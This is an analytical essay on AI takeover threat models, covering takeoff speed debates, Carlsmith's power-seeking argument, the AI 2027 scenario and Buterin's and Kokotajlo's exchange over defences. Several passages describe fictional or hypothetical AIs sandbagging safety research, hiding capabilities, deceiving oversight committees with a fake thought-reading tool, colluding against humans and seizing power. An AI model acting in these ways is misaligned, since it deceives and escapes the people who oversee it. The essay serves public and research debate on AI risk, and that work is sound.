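Yudkowsky described in 2008 how an AI without robots or factories might get that far. It would design proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines, e-mail the DNA sequences to laboratories that sell custom DNA, and pay someone to mix the vials that came back, or trick them into it. The first machines would then build better ones. Nobody knows whether machines like these are possible, and Bostrom's argument doesn't require them. But an AI in a basement needs some way to turn its thinking into physical power, and every slow step gives people time to notice.

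### Why nobody reacts in time

People can stop such a project only if they notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out before resistance stops working. The second phase shortens the time they have, and the secrecy of the third means they notice later. If the whole rise takes three days, a legislature that needs three months will act too late, however conscientious its members are. Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore have a reason to think governments would not react in time, and anyone who accuses them of sleepwalk bias has to show that the rise would be slower or easier to see than they assume.

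Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He compared these times with the usual gap between rivals in a technological race. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If the runner-up in AI is several months behind and the leader finishes its takeoff in a week, there will be only one superintelligence for a while. In a takeoff lasting decades, many projects would reach each stage at about the same time, so he thought a single winner was unlikely. He thought a moderate takeoff could produce either one winner or several.

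Institutions might fall behind at much lower speeds than Yudkowsky had in mind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of the last hundred years arriving in ten. Three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba. The same events would happen in the same order if every historical process sped up equally, but people wouldn't think ten times faster, and public bodies have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to reduce the problem but not remove it.

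The closest thing to a real test is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's answer, that many of the things that hold people back would not hold back an AI. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and an AI might not. A government also needs thousands of people to go along with its plan. However, the United States probably could not have conquered the Soviet Union. It had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory and much of its army. The American monopoly may therefore have fallen well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

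### How a small lead grows

If two projects grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes, so a 10% lead stays 10%. It grows if each project's growth rate rises with its ability. A common example is x′ = x², where x is a project's ability and x′ is how fast that ability is increasing. A project that starts at x₀ then has this ability at time *t*:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

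| Time | Leader, starting at 1.1 | Follower, starting at 1.0 | Leader divided by follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Nearly all of the gap opens at the end. At time 0.5, more than halfway to the point where the leader's curve becomes vertical, an observer would still see two close competitors.

The follower reaches every level of capability about 0.09 time units after the leader. If the leader's whole run takes ten months, the follower is always about one month behind. The outcome then depends on how much the leader can do in that month when it is 11 times as capable as the follower.

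Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the same point in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, he said, the existing ratios of power "all get preserved", but with faster-than-exponential growth "the ratio of the lead actually starts increasing". In his worst case, whoever first discovers some "magic leap" uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. Buterin sees why people want a world of many AIs under many owners, and says that ordinary political theory favours it, but he doubts that the competitors would stay close in power.

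The square in the equation is an assumption. In the more general form x′ = kxʳ, the exponent *r* depends on two opposing effects. More capable AI means more research, which raises *r*, but good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which lowers it. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1. When *r* is ½, the same 10% lead shrinks to less than 2% by the time the follower has grown 36-fold.

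The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a real developer has to design, train and test each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. As long as it stays above some minimum, ability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. If the generation time in the example above is fixed at 0.1, so that each round adds a tenth of x², the leader reaches about 6.1 and the follower 4.3 after nine rounds. The leader is then 43% ahead, rather than eleven to one. Five rounds later, though, the ratio is about 41 to one. A fixed generation time therefore gives the rest of the world longer to respond, but it does not stop the gap from growing. Ord thinks self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a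 few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

But if a physical limit kept both projects from getting beyond 20, the leader would reach it at time 0.86, when the follower is at 7, and the follower would catch up at 0.95. The ratio between them would stay below three to one, and the leader would have only that short interval to stop the follower for good.

Imitation and theft shorten the follower's delay. At time 0.9, halving the delay reduces the ratio from 11 to 6, and cutting it to a tenth reduces the ratio to 2. A thief who copies a finished model still needs enough computers to run it, and those are much harder to steal. A close race is also dangerous. Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about source code and research could make the race so close that a developer who pauses for safety loses.

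These ratios should not be read as ratios of power, because nobody knows how to put intelligence on such a scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which rise in a roughly straight line as programs improve. The ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds. An AI with 11 times its rival's score on some measure might be able to overpower it easily, or might just finish its research a little sooner.

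### Hanson and Christiano: progress that everyone shares

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the basement picture from the start. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at making better tools that it takes over the economy. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help its own staff build better ones. The laboratory produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext. These tools spread around the world, but the laboratory did not take over the economy. Hanson thought that useful abilities consist mostly of many small pieces of knowledge, which no single team can produce alone. Teams trade and copy these pieces, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

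Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet a fairly small set of changes took our ancestors from stone tools to spacecraft, and chimpanzees did not share the benefits.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to this example in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting apes for skill with technology, so it could miss a large and easy improvement for a long time, but AI developers are looking for such improvements. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, somebody will probably have built an adequate one, and a great many people will already be using it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even the four-year doubling would be fast by ordinary standards, at about 19% growth a year. AI transforms the economy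 earlier in Christiano's slow takeoff than in Yudkowsky's scenario, because weaker systems are already changing it before superintelligence arrives.

That would give governments something to see, although perhaps less than Christiano's test suggests. Yudkowsky answered that regulations might keep useful AI out of most of the economy until shortly before the end, and that a capable AI could hide the extent of its abilities. In either case, economic statistics would not show how capable AI had become.

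A slow takeoff doesn't rule out a single winner either. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of a few months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, even without a sudden jump. He later retracted part of this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), writing that his original argument was wrong. One weakness is that copying may also speed up, so that a lead of a few months shrinks to a few weeks. The same review quotes Christiano agreeing that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he thought this much less plausible for a company. That is a large concession, because a state that took over a leading company would gain its technical lead and already have an army.

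### When the opposition also has AI

The two sides in this debate mostly argued about whether one project would pull ahead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to make an argument that doesn't depend on the answer. He notes that people often conflate four kinds of takeoff: one that is rapid, one that breaks with past trends, one that leaves a single actor far ahead, and one that AI itself drives. A very rapid takeoff could still leave a dozen companies level with one another. Carlsmith thinks that all four would affect the risk but that none is necessary for a catastrophe.

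Whether an AI can seize power depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its own abilities. Carlsmith expects that opposition to be much better equipped than the world of 2021, with AI tools for detecting and resisting other AIs. An AI that is brilliant at breaking into today's computers will face the defences of its own time. Carlsmith also warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable", since an AI could outperform every individual expert without outperforming the best organisations with the best equipment. Some of the things an AI might want, such as advanced chips or new weapons, take laboratories and factories that are hard to hide.

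He also expects reactions to build on one another. A serious accident might lead companies to recall products, legislatures to pass laws and governments to agree on bans that had seemed impossible. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons by 2021 than there were.

Carlsmith also argues that opposition between AIs may not protect people. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them, even though no single person or institution rules the world. In the same way, many AIs could compete, trade and fight with one another while people gradually lost control of all of them. He thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in ways their makers did not intend and also did most of the world's scientific and economic work.

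The critics' argument therefore depends on whether AI systems would fail independently. Suppose ten companies each build a system that has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is about one in ten million. If all the companies use the same training method, and there is a 20% chance that the method itself is faulty, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 20%. Companies do copy one another's methods, which stops one project from getting far ahead but also makes the same failure in all of them more likely.

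Carlsmith adds that safe methods may cost money or reduce performance, which would leave people who defend themselves with trustworthy AI with the weaker systems. A misaligned AI might also behave well for years after its release, until other failures had disrupted society enough to make rebellion worthwhile. Still, he thought people might well correct such problems. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%.

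### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

A modest lead should not be enough for a takeover if everyone else would unite against the would-be ruler. Kokotajlo, who remained puzzled that history had so many rapid takeovers, had tested this idea in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa and Malacca, two major Asian ports, in 1510 and 1511 with a small Portuguese fleet. All three faced opponents who vastly outnumbered them, and Kokotajlo argued that modest advantages in technology and experience had been enough because the invaders could exploit existing rivalries.

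Albuquerque is important to the argument because the Portuguese had no help from disease around the Indian Ocean, whose peoples had long shared diseases with Europe. Disease explains much of what happened in the Americas. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of his people in 1520.

Historians object to the idea that a handful of Europeans did the conquering. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses how much the Spaniards depended on native allies and how long the conquest remained incomplete. At the siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs, who had their own reasons to fight. The Aztecs had driven him out of the city the year before, inflicting heavy losses. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers,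 and an independent Inca state held out until 1572. However, the historian Camilla Townsend warned in 2003 against playing down technology, and thought that steel, horses and ships had given the Spaniards a lasting advantage.

A list of famous conquerors also leaves out failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a small force with better weapons wins. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

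The historians' corrections give Cortés's small force much less of the credit, but they also weaken the assumption that threatened people will unite. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés first, then decided that his usefulness against the Aztecs outweighed the danger he posed to Tlaxcala. They may have been right, given what they knew, and the Spanish crown granted them privileges for generations. A company or government that is losing to a rival could make a similar bargain with an AI it does not fully trust. But Cortés could draw men and supplies from Cuba and then Spain, while an AI that had escaped its makers would have to find support among the people it was trying to displace. States also have centuries of practice at balancing, which means combining against whichever of them becomes too strong.

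### No fire alarm

Even if the takeoff leaves no time, people could act in the years before it. Yudkowsky explained why he did not expect them to in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which concerns AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He started from a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group look at one another's calm faces and fear seeming foolish. A fire alarm is useful because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even for people who had already smelled smoke.

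He argued that nothing comparable would announce that general AI was near. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Respectable experts would go on disagreeing about AI, and those who waited for agreement would act, as MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him, "too late to help much, in the best case". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

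The experiment is good evidence that groups can ignore an ambiguous danger, but its subjects were students who had just met, whereas a government can decide in advance which test results will oblige it to act. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described Britain as doing something close to this in 2024, when it was regulating little but building up its ability to evaluate AI models. He saw a downside to acting too early, because a government that raises a false alarm convinces many people to hate it. But he admitted that nobody knows whether a clear signal will come.

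### Yudkowsky and Soares on governments

Yudkowsky no longer rests his pessimism mainly on speed. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares say that whether more government involvement helps will depend on how governments get involved and how soon. Some officials say their country must win the race, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence if the technical problems remain unsolved. They allow that some of these officials may only have better chatbots in mind. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress generally did not believe AI companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence. They also fear that governments will treat AI as a normal technology and worry chiefly about overregulating it. They doubt that a joint international project to build superintelligence would be safe.

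In this version, governments may have plenty of time and still respond badly. The argument no longer depends on AI being developed in secret, but it does depend on what officials believe, which can change quickly. The remark about Congress is one adviser's impression from mid-2025. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed", but like Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it leaves room for hope if governments adopt a sufficiently aggressive policy.

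### What the progress of 2023 to 2026 refutes

The most capable AI systems of these years came from large companies with enormous data centres, not from a basement. Several of those companies stayed close to one another in capability, and hundreds of millions of people used their products. Hanson's picture of widely shared progress fits these facts better than Yudkowsky's, although Hanson had also expected more from databases of hand-written knowledge than they delivered. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI advanced much faster and earlier through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than he had led Hanson to expect.

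Even when AI progress is public, a company can keep its newest model secret for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months almost nobody outside the company and its partners could see how capable the best model was. If growth followed x′ = x² and the whole run took ten months, a seven-month delay would hide most of the run.

A few years of gradual progress also do not rule out a later jump. MIRI cites the board game Go, where computers went in about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Programs had been improving for decades, but steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in who wins. Similarly, an AI that is slightly worse than its makers at AI research may speed up their work only a little, but could replace them once it becomes slightly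 better than they are.

AI has only recently begun to do a large part of that research, so the feedback the sudden takeover scenario depends on has had little time to operate. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, reported in 2026 that over the previous three to five months AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo had by then lowered his estimate of how long a coding task AI must be able to handle before it can automate the work, from three years to one. This is evidence that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't show that one project is pulling ahead of the others.

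Yudkowsky's theory would also have been compatible with slower progress or a longer period of close competition, so its consistency with the events of these years is only weak evidence for it. A better test would use the quantity that Ord considers neglected. If the time a developer needs to produce each improved system fell from months to weeks, and the gap between the first and second companies widened at the same time, the original scenario would become much more plausible. Outsiders can measure the gap between released products, but only the companies know how far ahead their unreleased systems are.

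## AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin's reply

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which the dangerous AI belongs to a famous company and many people notice the danger while they could still stop it. In the sudden takeover scenario, by contrast, almost nobody sees the AI coming. *AI 2027* runs month by month to late 2027 and then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, J.D. Vance.

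### From coding assistant to superhuman researcher

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress (the discovery of better training methods) 50% faster than it would be without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. In March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and a shortage of chips for experiments keeps them from going faster.

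OpenBrain's staff can't set these models' goals directly, so they train the models to follow written rules and then test their behaviour. Outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, the training can't distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding at research and gaining influence, and it treats the rules as an annoyance. It doesn't try to escape from the data centre, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor.

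Researchers then find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October 2027 someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the decision about whether to keep using Agent-4 passes to an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives.

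In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It urges the United States to build new weapons, while China's AI urges Beijing to do the same. In 2029 the two countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its factories, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

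In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, cuts the channel through which the copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and questions the copies separately. They contradict one another, and the company shuts them down. Their replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President makes five trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power. Later models are trustworthy and humans stay in control, although at first only a committee of ten to twenty people holds that control. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this course and describes its assumptions about the technical problem as optimistic.

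### Does the scenario leave reactions out?

In the race ending of AI 2027, somebody tries to resist at nearly every stage. The criticism that catastrophe scenarios assume the rest of the world won't react therefore doesn't fairly apply to the people and governments in this one.

| Date in the story | Reaction | Why it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | The White House later offers job training and unemployment insurance and continues |
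| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the US attacks DeepCent's computers | China has too few chips to catch up, and the American attacks do little damage |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's American rivals ask for rules to slow it down | OpenBrain already has the President's support |
| August 2027 | China seeks an arms control treaty | American officials would rather increase their lead |
| October 2027 | After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause | The White House creates the Oversight Committee, which votes to continue |
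| November 2027 | China offers unprecedented concessions, and most Americans favour talks | OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that the US is winning |
| From December 2027 | A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power | Earlier predictions of disaster had not come true, and officials depend on Agent-5 |
| 2029 | Inspectors from both countries verify the switch to Consensus-1 | The AIs have designed the treaty and the new system to suit themselves |

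Up to November 2027, most of these efforts fail because American leaders fear losing to China. This shared cause makes the eight failures less of a coincidence than they might seem, but it also means they depend heavily on one assumption. If Washington had accepted a Chinese offer, several of the other reactions might have worked too.

The Oversight Committee is the clearest case of capture. The White House sets it up to control OpenBrain, but half of the argument inside it comes from people who want OpenBrain to win. Once Agent-5 exists, it also deceives the committee. It knows what evidence would make the members stop and makes sure none appears. It also builds them a fake tool for reading AI thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

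In AI 2027, speed matters most in the autumn of 2027. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, and December is "probably the last month" in which people could still have kept control. At Agent-4's pace, those two or three months contain roughly ten years of algorithmic progress. But nobody dies until mid-2030. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 still mostly obeys the rules, because people could probably switch it off. For the next two and a half years people fail to respond because hardly anyone in power sees a reason to. Average response rates are misleading when a danger is hidden like this, even if the takeover takes much longer than a week.

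AI 2027 also gives public anger real influence. Only two of the committee's ten members need to change their votes to turn one ending into the other, and in the slowdown ending they do so partly because of "immense public pressure". Most of the resistance the story leaves out is slower and duller. Courts hardly appear. America's allies hold summits, but the Netherlands never threatens to withhold the machines that chip factories need and only a Dutch company supplies.

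### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), published that July, Vitalik Buterin accepted the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, although he expected superhuman AI later. He objected that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it was. Yet in the same scenario, doctors can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and people can upload their minds to computers. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, Buterin wrote, the second-strongest should be able to fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

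Buterin would combine cleaner indoor air, constant testing that can detect unknown viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system to protect against engineered diseases. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Buterin guesses that better air could divide this number by 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and even a crude immune boost by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles, with an R0 of about 12 to 18, would then infect at most one person per case on average and stop spreading.

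Much of the estimated reduction in spread comes from testing, which helps only if the tests can detect the new disease. Without testing, the reduction is sixfold, and each person with a disease as contagious as measles would still infect two or three others. The estimate also assumes that nearly everybody has the equipment.

On hacking, Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects defenders to win eventually, because if everyone has AI that can find bugs, software developers will find them before release. To show that careful programmers already make fewer mistakes, he cites a trend line from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. His better argument uses the scenario's own numbers. If 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence is less powerful than the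 scenario assumes. *AI 2027* partly agrees, since a footnote to its slowdown ending cites a theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour cyberdefence.

An AI might instead persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader has the help of an only slightly less superhuman analyst. Taiwan already has an app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such a tool within a few years, but thinks it would help a great deal if politicians, civil servants and key company staff had one.

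All these defences rest on three preconditions that he states openly:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't break into every country's or city's defences at once.
- It doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security from one supplier.

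Buterin says that a war with such an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise that humans would win. But he argues that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position. The scenario partly supports him, because Agent-5 and Consensus-1 prioritise certainty over speed. However, an AI that patient could weaken the defences first and attack later, so deterrence would have to last as long as the AI remained misaligned.

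### How long is six months?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied point by point on the forum LessWrong, where other researchers joined in. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than his story, more like a war than a single strike, and said that he and his co-authors had kept the story simple partly to save words. He also agreed that defenders would have a better chance if AI took longer to develop. But he thought humanity's position would still be grim once the first superintelligence was misaligned and both its makers and the US government trusted it.

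Kokotajlo's main objection is that nobody would be left to build Buterin's defences. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy, absorb or ruin their competitors, and nearly all the new medicine and technology comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs. The "second-strongest" AI is therefore DeepCent's, which is also misaligned. A country also needs more than hardened computers to survive. Kokotajlo wrote that France might keep its power grid running and still lose to an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

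He feared that even an honest AI would be too late if it were six months behind. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the leader, but expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied that a takeover and the defences against it would both need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month lag "seems fine". If Davidson is right, a world where just one laboratory makes its AI safe is much less frightening, and merging all the laboratories into one project is a bad idea.

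The scenario's figures show why Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree. Its robot economy would double in about a year, so a side six months behind would have about 70% as many robots and factories, and countries have won wars with greater disadvantages. In September 2027, however, OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week, and at that pace six months would bring 26 years of progress. Davidson's answer works if factories decide the contest, but Kokotajlo's works if the stronger AI can think of an attack that the weaker one never considered, or can quietly sabotage its preparations.

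### Defences built by the attacker

The researchers then argued about whether OpenBrain's staff could make a misaligned AI build real defences. Kokotajlo imagined the company funding many impressive defensive projects but none that would work. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising ideas and asking human experts separately. If the experts thought of a great idea that the AI missed, the company would suspect it of holding back and could train it to stop.

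Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position towards OpenAI. He said outside experts could list ten ways for the company to prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI might be doing none of them, but people wouldn't agree that this proved bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison was wrong. A few non-profits have little influence over OpenAI, he argued, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot, and OpenBrain's staff have that kind of influence over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried juniors. The main difficulty is therefore getting somebody in charge to want to run the test and then believe the result.

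Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about the whole of Buterin's essay. The best AIs in the story are all on the same side, so they could fail to produce important defences or produce poor ones. Buterin's picture needs power to be spread among many more independent developers. Demski added that even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, which is Carlsmith's worry about shared faults.

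Finnveden feared that several misaligned superintelligences would join forces against humanity and divide what they took. Davidson asked why they wouldn't rather deal with humans. He argued that a single defector could expose all the others, and that humans could offer it property under laws they intend to keep, whereas the conspirators would be planning to break the law and would have reason to distrust each other's promises. Like the Tlaxcalans, each AI would have to choose an ally, and humans could compete to be chosen. Finnveden favoured making such offers but doubted they would work reliably. He thought people would probably not offer enough, even if it would save them, and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually learn to make useful deals while humans might not.

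Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had prepared for chatbots encouraging delusions by building an AI to talk people out of them. If defence automatically kept up with danger, he argued, such an AI should already exist. His example is a fair warning that a possible defence may not be ready in time. But this problem had few victims and nobody had much to gain by preparing for it, whereas governments pay for air defence long before an attack.

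The two men were closer on policy. Buterin wanted to slow down the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and warned against relying on one dominant AI in the hope that it is benevolent. Kokotajlo agreed with the warning. But Buterin also preferred to "armor the sheep", meaning to make the world less vulnerable, rather than hunt down threats. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that we deal with murder by catching murderers because we can't give everyone body armour. He also said that the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy.

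### The unwritten rival scenario

Kokotajlo ended by challenging Buterin to write his own version in a few pages. It should start with defences people could begin building now, show where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and continue to about 2035, explaining how misaligned AIs fail to take over even though political and corporate leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to make the dates work. For example, the personal analysts have to exist before Agent-5 starts to undermine whoever is building them, but nobody in the story can build them until 2028. He gave Davidson the same challenge.

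Neither seems to have published such a scenario. A critic may have other priorities, so this doesn't prove that it can't be done, but it leaves an important gap in Buterin's case. He has shown that defences are possible in a world with such technology, but not who would install them, in what order, and with whose AI.

### Later dates and early politics

The title caused some of the confusion about the forecast. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which each thought it as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo regretted not taking a colleague's advice to call it "AI 2028". In July 2025 the authors revised their forecasting model, which delayed its median date for superhuman coding by about a year and a half, but in 2026 AI improved faster than they had expected.

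*AI 2027* often predicted the direction of political events correctly but got the timing wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that the US government "wakes up" in early 2027, perhaps because of AI's value in cyberwarfare, and turns the companies into something like defence contractors. The real Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in June and July 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding security flaws, nine months before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the story. Alexander also credits the scenario with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though he is judging his own work.

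China has matched the scenario less closely. In AI 2027, its leaders start merging the country's AI research into one collective in mid-2026, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have remained separate companies. The White House in the scenario only tightens its restrictions on chip exports, while President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips. AI 2027 also includes no new AI laws for 2025 or 2026, but California passed one in September 2025 on the safety of the most advanced models.

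These differences mostly mean that institutions reacted earlier and in more varied ways than *AI 2027* described. They don't show whether the reactions would work, because the decisive failures in the scenario come after September 2027, when Agent-4 exists. One exchange was uncomfortably close to the scenario, though. When an interviewer asked Vance in May 2025 whether the US might pause AI development, he said that he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a hostile critique, cites his answer as evidence that the scenario had failed to make officials take a pause seriously, since they still thought a pause might harm America in a race. Vance may well have held this view before he read the scenario.

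### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a second long scenario, in which the response to AI succeeds. It sets out "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains how the two countries could make a deal without trusting each other:

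1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can restrict sales to licensed buyers and send inspectors.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
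3. They move the chips to secure data centres that both sides can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, software on the chips would eventually let either country halt their work at any time.

Companies then keep developing AI under a limit on its abilities that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts and spend years using those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. They wait no longer than that because treaties tend to break down and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might catch up after a decade or so. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the files that contain a finished AI, so outsiders can check their work.

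Alexander argues that reacting to problems as they come up isn't enough, because events may move too fast and a government also needs some idea of what it is trying to achieve. In *AI 2027*, Congress and the public are furious after the leak, but they want different things, and their anger leads to only one new institution, the Oversight Committee.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Plan A "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The scenario requires China and other countries to act in their own interests, but it assumes that America acts wisely. It therefore helps show how much danger would remain after a good response, but it is almost no evidence of how likely that response is.

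In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the two governments could agree on terms. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection would not resolve this disagreement over terms. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that if politicians came to believe in superintelligence, they might take over the companies instead, which would be popular and easier to explain.

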